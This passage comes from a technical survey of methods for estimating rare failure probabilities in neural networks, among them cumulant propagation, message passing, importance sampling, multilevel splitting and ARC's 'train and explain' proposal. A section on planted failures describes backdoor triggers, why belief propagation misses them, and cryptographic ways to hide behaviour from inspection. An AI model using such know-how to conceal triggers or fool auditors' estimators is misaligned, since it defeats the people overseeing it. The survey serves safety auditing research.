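Plain sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that, which is over 1,000 times the computation. Cumulant propagation remained the most accurate method down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/N. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

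For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant extrapolation came second and Gaussian extrapolation third. The skewness of z therefore matters for rare events, and calculating it from the weights is more accurate than estimating it from a few thousand samples. Gaussian extrapolation did about as well when its mean and variance came from cumulant propagation instead of from samples, so most of its error came from ignoring skewness and higher cumulants.

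This test is stricter than the squared-error standard for a single random layer, which an estimate of zero could pass. Here the error is relative to the size of the probabilities in each group, so an estimate of zero always has an error of 100%. However, the measure gives most weight to the larger probabilities in a group, so a low error could hide poor estimates of the smaller ones.

### Why the estimates fail further out

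A calculation for a single score suggests why the method stops working at very low probabilities. Suppose z has mean 0, variance 1 and a small skewness s. With cumulants up to the third order, the estimated probability that z exceeds t is

Φ(−t) + (s/6)(t² − 1)φ(t),

where Φ(−t) is the Gaussian answer and φ is the standard Gaussian density. The table compares this with the true probability when z follows a gamma distribution, a standard skewed curve, or its mirror image.

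| Skewness | Threshold t | Gaussian estimate | With third cumulant | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.65 × 10⁻³ | 1.66 × 10⁻³ |
| −0.05 | 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 1.07 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| −0.05 | 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Including the third cumulant removes nearly all the error at t = 3. At t = 5, the corrected estimate is 21% too low in one case and negative in the other. The correction relative to the Gaussian answer grows roughly as st³/6. Once this ratio is close to 1, the omitted terms matter too.

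### How the cavity method differs

Cumulant propagation and the cavity method both start from the weights of a particular network. Cumulant propagation describes how the network behaves on typical inputs and extrapolates to failures. The cavity method sends messages backward from the failure condition, so its final estimates describe the inputs that cause failures.

| | Cumulant propagation | Multi-layer message passing |
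|---|---|---|
| Passes through the network | One, forward only | Many, forward and backward |
| Correlations between neurons | Calculated explicitly up to order K | Enter through repeated messages |
| Approximation | Expansion around a Gaussian for typical inputs | Simple distributions adjusted for the failure condition |
| Operations per layer at width n | About n³ for K = 2 | About n² per round |
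| Main danger | The expansion fails far from typical inputs | Messages fail to converge or miss some failures |
| Tests on rare outputs | Random networks | None published |

Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same network, so any prediction about which does better in the far tail is untested.

Cumulant propagation should do better when many neurons each contribute a little to a failure, as in the earlier example with 10,000 hidden neurons. It also has no convergence problem and is not restricted to one way of failing when there are several.

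The cavity method should do better when a failure needs one neuron to behave very unusually, as in the earlier example of a single ReLU neuron whose output must exceed 6. In that example, adding the third cumulant to the Gaussian estimate gave about 10⁻¹⁹, still ten billion times too low, while backward messages led to the correct answer.

The skewness example also suggests that focusing on failures can help even without more detailed statistics. Saddlepoint approximation, a standard technique, shifts the centre of the expansion to the threshold. With the same mean, variance and skewness as before, it gives 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ at t = 5, both within 15% of the true values. A similar method for networks could use backward messages to locate the failing inputs, then calculate covariances around them. This would probably work poorly if the failing inputs formed several separate groups.

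### Training with the estimate

Cumulant propagation can also guide training, because its estimates change smoothly with the weights. Ordinary training reduces a network's average loss on sampled inputs, so it does nothing to prevent a dangerous event that is too rare to appear in those samples. An analytical estimate of the loss could still include that event's contribution.

Wu and colleagues tried a simple version called mechanistic distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy a larger "teacher". The teacher had random weights and width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. They estimated the average squared difference between the networks' outputs by propagating covariances through both networks together. They compared this method with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as much computation per step.

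Mechanistic distillation worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. This may be because errors from random sampling tend to average out over many steps, while an analytical estimate can be wrong in the same direction each time. The experiment did not involve rare events, so it did not test the main safety benefit.

Another possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as it learns, and the method's guarantees apply only to random weights. The Alignment Research Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each training step, which the center expects to be much harder.

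## What has been measured on trained networks?

No published study of rare failures in trained networks uses spin-glass message passing, so the results below come from other methods. A message-passing estimator would have to beat them. On small language models, even the best methods are typically off by a factor of four or more, and their ranking depends on how errors are scored. Counts with guaranteed accuracy exist only for much simpler networks.

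### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The three models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They give each of the 48,262 tokens in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, and output the token with the highest logit. The rare event is outputting one particular target token.

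The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, random English words, and random capitals after "He screamed:". Each input was 21 to 34 tokens long, with every token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could run the model about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times, which is too few to measure any of these probabilities by random sampling.

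In the model's last step, each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the final activation, so the target token has the largest logit if 48,261 linear inequalities hold. The activations that satisfy them form an intersection of half-spaces, as in the earlier problem of a layer that outputs only zeros, but here the final activations do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

### Two ways to search and one simple fit

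Two of the estimators use importance sampling, drawing inputs that favour the target token.

The first, independent token gradient importance sampling, keeps the tokens independent but multiplies the probability of token x at position i by exp(s_i(x)/T). The score s_i(x) is a gradient-based linear estimate of how much that token raises the target logit. The temperature T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. The scores and the new distribution depend on each other, so the method updates them in turn over 256 batches of 256 inputs.

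The first method misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a target logit that is high only if the last two tokens match. The second method, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling, multiplies the probability of a whole input by exp(target logit/T). There are too many inputs to sample from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through them. Each step uses gradients to propose changing one token, then accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, each input appears as often as the distribution requires. The proposals come from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. The method needs the distribution's normalising constant, which is a partition function, and estimates it from the same samples.

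The other two estimators extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs, so they do not need an input that produces the target token. The simpler one, Gaussian logit difference, records how far the target logit falls below the highest logit, fits a Gaussian to these gaps, and estimates the chance that the gap is zero.

### Quadratic logit decomposition

The other extrapolation method assumes that two parts of an activation are independent. It works as follows:

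1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the final activations. Rescale them so that every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated, which is called whitening.
2. Find the shortest whitened activation that makes the target token win. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely way to win.
3. Split every activation into a part **a** along that direction and a remainder **b**.
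4. Combine every **a** with every **b**, and report the fraction of these n² (about 4.3 billion) combinations in which the target wins.

Because the winning region is convex, the values of **a** that win with a given **b** form a single interval. After sorting the values of **a**, the method can quickly count those inside the interval without checking the combinations one by one.

Whitening makes **a** and **b** uncorrelated, but they may still be dependent. Suppose the target wins only if both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme on one input in 10,000. The method then estimates a probability of 10⁻⁸. But the true probability is 10⁻⁴ if the same inputs make both parts extreme, and zero if no input does. Both cases are possible even when the correlation across all inputs is zero.

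Both parts must also contribute to the event for the method to save samples. For Gaussian parts and a probability of 10⁻⁹, about 30,000 samples are enough if **a** and **b** matter equally. If **b** matters twice as much, the method needs about 100,000, and if only one part matters, it needs a billion, the same as random sampling.

When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. More samples should eventually remove the error from an uneven split, so they attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

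### Results after calibration

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimise the loss, leaving out the token they were scoring.

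The table shows the average loss, with the root-mean-square error factor in parentheses. The factors come from a second set of fits that minimised the squared error in ln p.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for every token | 2.49 (13) | 2.59 (14) | 2.62 (14) |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 (11) | 2.50 (12) | 2.48 (12) |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 (7.1) | 2.09 (9.2) | 2.16 (9.3) |
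| Independent token gradient | 1.37 (4.4) | 1.70 (6.0) | 1.92 (7.5) |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 (6.1) | 1.65 (5.9) | 1.48 (5.3) |

Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average. The independent-token method got worse with depth, probably because deeper models are less linear and respond more to combinations of tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition also got worse with depth, and on hexadecimal inputs to the four-layer model its loss was 2.43, barely better than the 2.48 for a constant estimate.

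The calibration uses true probabilities that an auditor would not have, so every method looks better than it would in an audit. The comparison also favors importance sampling, which used at least 65,536 new model runs for each target token, while quadratic logit decomposition reused the same runs for all of them. However, ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the two tested.

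The task is also easier than a real audit in some ways. Real prompts do not consist of independent tokens. A developer could block a single dangerous token, but the harmful behaviour that worries auditors usually takes many tokens.

### Multilevel splitting

Another approach breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. Suppose a score s measures how close an input is to failure, and the network fails when s reaches L_K. For increasing thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K,

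p = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

If each factor is 0.4, a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, and a few thousand samples can measure each factor well.

Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied this method, called multilevel splitting, to image classifiers. They report that it reproduced the results of formal verification on benchmark problems, scaled to larger networks and estimated violation probabilities accurately. Finding no violation is only statistical evidence that the network is safe.

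Splitting needs to make small random changes to its samples, which is easy with images but awkward with text. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore change the final activations instead of the text. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, their method works as follows:

1. Start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs. Score each by the target logit minus the highest other logit, so the target wins when the score is above zero.
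2. Set the threshold so that the best 40% survive, and multiply the running estimate by 0.4.
3. Copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again. Move each copy through 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero, using the actual surviving fraction at the last level.

The random steps in step 3 require a formula for how likely each activation is. Parulekar and Liu whiten the activations and treat the 512 coordinates as independent Student-t variables with five degrees of freedom. The method therefore estimates the event's probability under this fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability over real inputs. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text, which is also a problem for quadratic logit decomposition.

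The choice of distribution strongly affects tail probabilities. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 6 with probability 10⁻⁹, and this Student-t variable with probability about 10⁻³. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model. The estimate was at least a thousand times too low for 11 tokens with the Gaussian, for one with the Student-t, and for none when the coordinates shared a heavy tail, so that several could be extreme at once. The random steps seemed to explore each level well, so Parulekar and Liu attribute the worst underestimates mainly to the fitted distribution.

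### Why the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu also designed a loss that works without calibration. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, as before, it is

p^(α−2) × the integral from p to q of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small positive constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high has the same loss as one ten times too low. The table gives the loss for four errors, with ε = 0.

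| Error in the estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Parulekar and Liu then scored the original estimates with no calibration. They also fixed a bug in the code for quadratic logit decomposition, which made it more accurate. These are the average losses:

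| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,000 | 860 |
| Independent token gradient | 225 | 443 | 707 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

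Splitting does best at α = 1.5, although the two-layer result is close to a tie. Quadratic logit decomposition does best at α = 2 because it usually overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates are closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and a few are so low that they dominate the average loss at α = 2. For the two-layer model, the hexadecimal inputs alone account for about 93% of the splitting method's loss. They also cause the near-tie at α = 1.5. Without them, the average loss would be 19 for splitting and 52 for quadratic logit decomposition.

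Without Wu and Hilton's calibration, the importance sampling methods fall from first place to last because they often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. The calibration had replaced those zeros with a reasonable positive guess.

All the uncalibrated estimates are poor. Even the best loss at α = 1.5 was 17, the same as if every estimate were off by a factor of about 110. Repeating the runs would not help much, because both activation-based methods gave nearly the same estimate for a given token each time.

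The ground-truth probabilities are also uncertain, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting was no longer the best method on every model at α = 1.5. Splitting's advantage is largest for the rarest tokens. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting on the two-layer and four-layer models. It is also 300 to 400 times faster per token.

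An auditor who mainly fears missing a dangerous model would prefer α = 2, but the resulting method could raise many false alarms.

### An estimate from the weights

The methods described so far all begin with sampled inputs. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) tested an estimate based on a trained network's weights alone. A deduction-projection estimator alternates exact calculations with simplifications. For example, covariance propagation simplifies by treating each layer's activations as Gaussian.

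Wu trained 16 recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. Each had fewer than 100 parameters and was trained to identify the position of the second-largest of four to eight Gaussian numbers. The quantity to estimate was each network's accuracy.

A ReLU network is linear on any region of inputs where the same neurons are on, and each such region is an intersection of half-spaces. Wu's estimator goes through the neurons in order and splits each region into an "on" part and an "off" part. It updates each part's probability, mean and covariance as if the inputs there were Gaussian. To stop the number of regions from doubling at every neuron, it keeps only the 10,000 most probable. This resembles single-pass expectation propagation, which never revisits an earlier constraint to improve its approximation.

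For a network with four inputs and three neurons per step, the estimated accuracy was consistently too low by many percentage points, but it was still useful for training. Wu adjusted the weights of 16 networks that had finished ordinary training to raise the estimate, and this improved the true accuracy of 11. A sampling-based objective designed for the same purpose improved 14, and did better than Wu's estimator on 13.

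This estimator would have extra problems with rare failures. It gives impossible events a positive probability, because a Gaussian never reaches zero. Its answer also depends on the order of the constraints. If it drops all but the most probable regions, it may drop every region that contains a failure. Wu suggests passing information about the constraints in both directions, so that the approximation is most accurate where it matters for the final answer. The backward messages in the cavity method do this.

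### Counting failures in binarised networks

The closest work to counting solutions on a trained network uses binarised networks, in which each neuron has only two possible values. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) presents NPAQ, a tool that translates such a network and a property of its output into a logical formula. The number of solutions to the formula equals the number of inputs whose output has the property.

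An approximate model counter such as ApproxMC3 can then estimate the number of solutions by adding random parity constraints, each of which removes about half of those that remain. In the first section's example, with 100 input bits and a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, there are about 1.3 × 10²¹ bad inputs. After 60 random constraints, about 1,100 would remain, and the program could list them and multiply their number by 2⁶⁰. A low failure probability does not by itself make this slow, but finding the remaining solutions can take exponentially long.

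NPAQ lets the user choose an error tolerance and a confidence level, and guarantees that the estimate falls within the tolerance with at least that probability. None of the language-model methods above offers such a guarantee.

In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang and Tan (2025) build the constraints for binarised neurons directly into the solver and the model counter. Their system gave fully certified results for 99% of queries about whether an input with a given property exists, and for 86% of queries about how many such inputs exist.

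Ordinary belief propagation is normally infeasible for a neuron with 1,000 inputs, but it can be feasible in binarised networks. If the weights are also +1 or −1, a neuron's output depends only on how many of its inputs match its weights, so a running tally of matches gives the exact messages in roughly a million operations. The messages might still fail to converge, as Kuck and colleagues found on formulas from practical applications.

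### A test for message passing

A good test would start with networks whose failure probabilities are known exactly and then move towards language models:

| Network | True probability | Main method to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Trained binarised network with 30 input bits | Check all 1.07 billion inputs | Approximate model counting |
| Digit decoder with 20 Gaussian inputs, described earlier | 10 billion random samples | Covariance and cumulant propagation |
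| Wu and Hilton's three transformers | At least 4.3 billion random samples per distribution | Quadratic logit decomposition and splitting |

The first two kinds of network should be tested before and after training, with the failure condition adjusted so that failures are about equally rare in both tests. If the estimates are accurate only before training, the learned weights are the likely cause of the later errors.

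Baker and colleagues' software has no component for attention layers, so a simpler first step on the transformers would be to apply message passing only to the final activations. One could fit a Gaussian to them and use expectation propagation to estimate the probability that all 48,261 inequalities hold. This would avoid splitting each activation into two independent parts, but the estimate would probably be too low, because a Gaussian gave severe underestimates in Parulekar and Liu's test and expectation propagation also underestimates when many constraints overlap.

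Each true probability should be estimated from at least 100 observed failures, which keeps its standard error to about 10%. With 4.3 billion samples, the test can therefore only cover probabilities above about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The estimates should be scored without calibration, at both α = 1.5 and α = 2. The results should also include how often the messages fail to converge and how often the estimate is less than a tenth of the true probability, because an average loss can hide both problems.

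Every method should get the same computing time, including random sampling and a constant guess. Comparing the message-passing method with its first forward pass would also show whether the backward messages improve the estimate. On the transformers with one, two and four layers, the losses to beat are 17, 51 and 28 at α = 1.5, and 7.9, 2,000 and 860 at α = 2.

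## What in a trained network could make the estimates wrong?

Message passing gives accurate counts when a problem looks random. The theory assumes that weights are independent, loops have little effect, sums over many inputs are close to Gaussian, and the input distribution is simple. Training can break all these assumptions, sometimes without making any single weight or neuron look unusual.

### Independent weights

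A network's weights are random and independent when training begins, but the first training step makes them dependent. Suppose a network like the earlier one has 10,000 Gaussian inputs, 10,000 hidden neurons, which we take to be linear for simplicity, and a score s = Σ_j a_j h_j, where each a_j is +0.01 or −0.01. One step of gradient descent on a single example x changes the weight W_ji by an amount proportional to a_j x_i, so the first layer now contains a copy of the pattern in the second.

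Suppose training has added 2u_j v_i/10,000 to each weight, where u_j is the sign of a_j and each v_i is +1 or −1. Each addition is only 2% of a typical weight, but their effects on the score all reinforce one another and raise its variance from 1 to 5. If the network fails when the score exceeds 6, the failure probability rises from one in a billion to about one in 270.

The variance of each hidden neuron rises by only 0.04%, so an estimate that treats the neurons as independent stays at about 10⁻⁹. Multi-layer message passing, with enough damping to make it converge, gives about 0.72%, twice the true value. Adding one variable, z = Σ_i v_i x_i/100, makes the estimate exact. This variable is a standard Gaussian, and given z, the score is Gaussian with mean 2z and variance 1, so averaging over z gives the true probability. This only works if someone has identified the pattern v.

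Montanari describes the theory for a similar case, a random matrix plus a faint pattern of this kind. The analysis of approximate message passing still works there because it tracks the pattern separately from the noise. Mathematicians have also extended the theory to independent non-Gaussian weights, rotationally invariant matrices and some "semirandom" matrices, but trained weights may not belong to any of these classes.

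### Loops

Any two hidden neurons that share inputs create short loops, so even a random network is full of them. In a random network, these loops add little error to the estimates because their effects mostly cancel. The correlation between two neurons' weighted sums is Σ_i W_ji W_ki. With 10,000 inputs, the sum has 10,000 terms of size about 1/10,000 with random signs, so its typical size is about 0.01. If training makes both neurons respond to the same feature, the signs agree and the correlation can approach 1.

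Reusing weights creates more loops. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to be much harder to analyse than ordinary layered ones. A chatbot poses a similar problem because it uses the same weights for every word of its answer.

Parity constraints show how large the errors can get. Suppose a network fails only if m conditions all hold, each requiring a certain group of two or more input bits to contain an even (or odd) number of 1s. Uniform messages are a fixed point of belief propagation, because if the other bits in a group are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the condition gives no information about the remaining bit. At this fixed point, every condition holds with probability 1/2 and the Bethe formula gives a failure probability of 2⁻ᵐ.

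The conditions are linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0. If only r of them are independent, the rest either follow from those r or contradict them. The true probability is therefore 2⁻ʳ if the equations are consistent and 0 if they are not. For m = 40, the estimate is always 9.1 × 10⁻¹³:

| Independent conditions r | True probability | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ | None |
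| 30, consistent | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 1,000 times too low |
| 20, consistent | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | About a million times too low |
| Below 40, contradictory | 0 | Failure is impossible |

The earlier triangle, in which all pairs had to be equal, is the case m = 3 and r = 2. Chertkov and Chernyak's loop formula also explains the error exactly. When m = 40 and r = 20, there are 2²⁰ − 1 dependent sets of equations, and each contributes a loop correction of +1 or −1. If the equations are consistent, every correction is +1 and the estimate is multiplied by 2²⁰. If they contradict one another, the corrections add up to −1 and the corrected estimate is zero.

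Tests on random problems would probably never reveal this error. If each condition used a random half of 100 input bits, the chance of any dependence among 40 conditions would be less than one in 10¹⁸. Belief propagation's estimate would therefore be right on practically every random example, but a million times too low on a network that had learned to check the same facts in several ways.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds r in a few thousand steps by using the linear structure, but belief propagation has no step that detects this structure.

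### Gaussian activations

The 30-condition row in the table also shows how cumulant methods can fail. Suppose 40 neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network fails when all of them output +1. The neurons form ten groups of four, and in each group the fourth output is the product of the other three. Any three neurons in a group are independent, so all the means, covariances and third-order cumulants match those of 40 independent neurons. The cumulants first differ at fourth order. A method that stops at third order would estimate the failure probability as 2⁻⁴⁰, about 1,000 times lower than the true value of 2⁻³⁰.

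The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects training to make some high-order correlations like these much more important, but gives no measurements. In 2025, ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work even for networks with one very wide random hidden layer where only the output layer is trained, because in the worst case the largest cumulants need not be the low-order ones. ARC's alternative was to write the network as a polynomial in the inputs, store the coefficients as advice for the estimator, and compute the output's statistics from them. It had not found an efficient way to compute those statistics unless the hidden layer was enormous.

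The measured evidence comes from small transformers, where Parulekar and Liu's Gaussian fit gave severe underestimates. This shows that the tails of trained activations can be far from Gaussian, but not how large the errors would be if one calculated the distribution from the weights instead of fitting it.

### Real inputs

Most of the theory assumes independent inputs, but the words in real prompts depend strongly on one another. ARC suggests adding a generative model to the network being analysed, to turn random noise into realistic inputs for the original network. Message passing would then have to handle both networks, and any error in the generative model would affect the estimate.

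Some facts about inputs have to come from data. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. The post argues that learning such facts from samples is safe because nobody has optimised the world to fool an auditor, whereas gradient descent has heavily optimised the network. Hostile users are an exception, since they choose inputs to cause failures.

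A good model of the input distribution can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare failure probability. Suppose a network fails when a single input exceeds 6, and the input is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean close to 0. With 10,000 samples, we can estimate the mean to within about 0.01, which gives the failure probability of roughly 10⁻⁹ to within about 6%. Random sampling would need hundreds of billions of samples to be as accurate. But if the input isn't Gaussian and has heavier tails, the same calculation could give an estimate a million times too low.

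Correlations between rare features cause the same difficulty. In the first section's example of 20 features, the failure probability depended enormously on whether the same inputs tend to activate all of them. Whether they do may depend entirely on how people write, in which case no one could find out by analyzing the weights.

### Planted failures

Planting a solution means choosing it first and then building the problem around it. An attacker can plant a failure by training a network to fail when its input contains a secret trigger, and ordinary training might do something similar by accident. Planted failures resemble a hidden cluster of solutions, which message passing may never reach if its messages start with no information.

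Parity constraints again give an example we can calculate. Suppose an input has 100 bits, and the trigger is a secret setting of 30 of them. The network makes 45 checks instead of storing the trigger directly. Each check tests whether three of the 30 bits have the same parity as in the trigger, and the network fails only if every check passes. The true failure probability is at least 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹. Belief propagation from a uniform start gives 2⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too low by a factor of at least 2¹⁵, or about 33,000.

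Message passing would give the same estimate, 2⁻⁴⁵, if the 45 required parities were random. The checks would then almost always contradict one another, and when they do, the network never fails. 2⁻⁴⁵ is exactly the average failure probability over all possible choices of the parities. The messages therefore reflect this average and contain nothing that distinguishes the planted network.

Starting the messages slightly in favor of the correct values is not enough to change this. Suppose they initially give each trigger bit a 55% chance of having its correct value, which is a bias of 0.1. A check multiplies the biases of two bits to get its message to the third, which therefore has a bias of only 0.01. Each bit combines four or five such messages, so its bias falls to about 0.045, and after another round it is below 0.01. If the messages instead start at 70%, the bias grows from 0.4 to nearly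 0.6 in one round and keeps growing. Nearly all the bits then settle on their correct values, and the Bethe formula gives about 2⁻³⁰. These figures ignore short loops, which would matter somewhat in such a small problem.

A planted pattern can be easier to find when each constraint involves only two variables. In Montanari's example, a faint pattern is hidden in a random matrix, and the algorithm starts from the average value of the pattern's entries. If +1 and −1 are equally common, that average is zero and the messages stay at zero. A random start instead has a small overlap with the pattern, about 0.01 for 10,000 entries. If the pattern's strength is 2, each round roughly doubles the overlap, so the algorithm finds the pattern in about seven rounds, but the overlap fades if the strength is below 1.

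### Detectable in principle, but not in practice

Gaussian elimination would quickly find the 45 parity checks, so belief propagation's failure there isn't evidence that other algorithms would fail. But some planted structures appear to be impossible to find with any known efficient method, even though unlimited computation would find them.

Montanari describes a case in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass. With random couplings, the best arrangement of the spins scores about 0.763 per spin. Researchers have constructed another distribution of couplings whose best score is close to 1, but a broad class of powerful algorithms cannot distinguish the two. If "failure" means a score above 0.9, the first system has no failures and the second has at least one. An estimator from this class couldn't reliably give the right answer for both.

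How much this gap matters depends on how rare the hidden failure is. If its probability is well above 1/N, N random samples will include it, however well it is hidden. In the spin-glass example, the arrangements close to a single planted one are an exponentially small share of all arrangements, so even a correct estimate of their probability might look reassuring. Such rare failures still matter if an attacker knows the trigger, or if the inputs change so that the trigger becomes more common. An auditor can partly account for this by estimating the failure probability under a distribution that makes suspected triggers more likely.

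Someone can also use cryptographic constructions to hide behaviour in a network so well that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would reveal it. This is a worst-case result and does not show that ordinary training produces such networks.

### Is good estimation possible at all?

Critics of low probability estimation think these problems may make it unworkable. Suppose we want to estimate how likely a chatbot is to answer a prompt of ten random dictionary words with a long reply that ends with a threat to kill the user. A huge number of unlikely stories could lead to that ending, and a useful estimate would have to account for their total probability. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

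The number of routes does not by itself make an estimate impossible. The estimate for SHA-256 can cover a huge number of inputs without listing any because the function's outputs look random. A chatbot's stories don't look random, so an estimator would need some other way to group them, and nobody has shown one.

A less demanding standard would capture only the correlations that the network represents. This would be enough to catch a model whose failure is triggered by a particular signal, if the model contains an estimate of how often that signal appears. Critics reply that extracting that estimate is a different problem, closer to finding out what a model represents as true than to carrying probabilities through its layers. They also say it is unclear what this standard means for accidental failures, where the network may contain no estimate.

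Training a network to lower its estimated failure probability also rewards changes that merely make the estimate too low. An inaccurate estimate can still be useful for training, as Wu's experiment with small recurrent networks showed, but that experiment did not involve rare failures, and its networks were too small to contain much that the estimator would miss.

### Explaining a network while training it

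The Alignment Research Center's main answer is to give the estimator an explanation of the network's structure. ARC's "train and explain" proposal has three parts:

- A training algorithm T uses random bits s to produce weights θ.
- An explaining algorithm E sees the same random bits and produces an explanation π. It may take at most a constant multiple of T's running time.
- An estimator uses θ and π to estimate the network's average output. It should be at least as accurate as random sampling in the same amount of time, on average over s.

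An explanation could simply state the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and requires the estimator to compute the average over x for a randomly chosen c. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context. The explanation can be about as long as the weights, and humans don't need to be able to read it.

Monitoring training could reveal facts that are hard to recover afterwards. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps the one that fails most often. The final weights may show no reason for the high failure rate, but E monitored the selection and can report it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* makes the same argument about deliberately hidden behaviour and concludes that monitoring training is necessary.

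If E takes as long as T, training takes twice as long, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. But the proposal is a conjecture that a suitable E exists for every T, and it doesn't include a method for building one.

In the post *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director separates two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The director considers the first very likely but gives the second less than a 50% chance, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

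### Separating structure from randomness

An explanation should describe a network's structure and let the estimator treat the rest as random. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. Only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the 49% is a coincidence of how the 1,024 possible settings of those bits turned out. The explanation should state that only those 10 bits matter, and the estimator can then check the 1,024 settings itself.

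In the parity example with m = 40 and r = 20, the explanation would list the 20 redundant conditions. Belief propagation could drop them and would then give the correct answer, 2⁻²⁰. In the linear network example, the explanation would be the pattern v, and the remaining weights really are random.

If a trained network has structure that would mislead an estimator, that structure should also allow a shorter description of the network's weights, so one way to look for it is to try compressing them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that a method that works on random networks would also work on any network that cannot be compressed further. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a related hope, that one could treat a trained network as a random example of a more complex architecture. If that worked, the cavity method, which is designed for typical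 members of a random family, might apply to the new architecture.

The shortest description may be useless, however. The Mike's-Eye View post notes that a short program and a random seed fully describe AlphaZero, the game-playing system, because they are enough to repeat its training. But that description gives little direct information about how AlphaZero plays. The post suggests using a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. The Alignment Research Center also doubts that its original compression proposal works as stated, because if a network begins by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the useful structure may be in the scrambled result.

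The Mike's-Eye View post calls many of the ideas in this part of the program half-baked. It says that the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

### The no-coincidence conjecture

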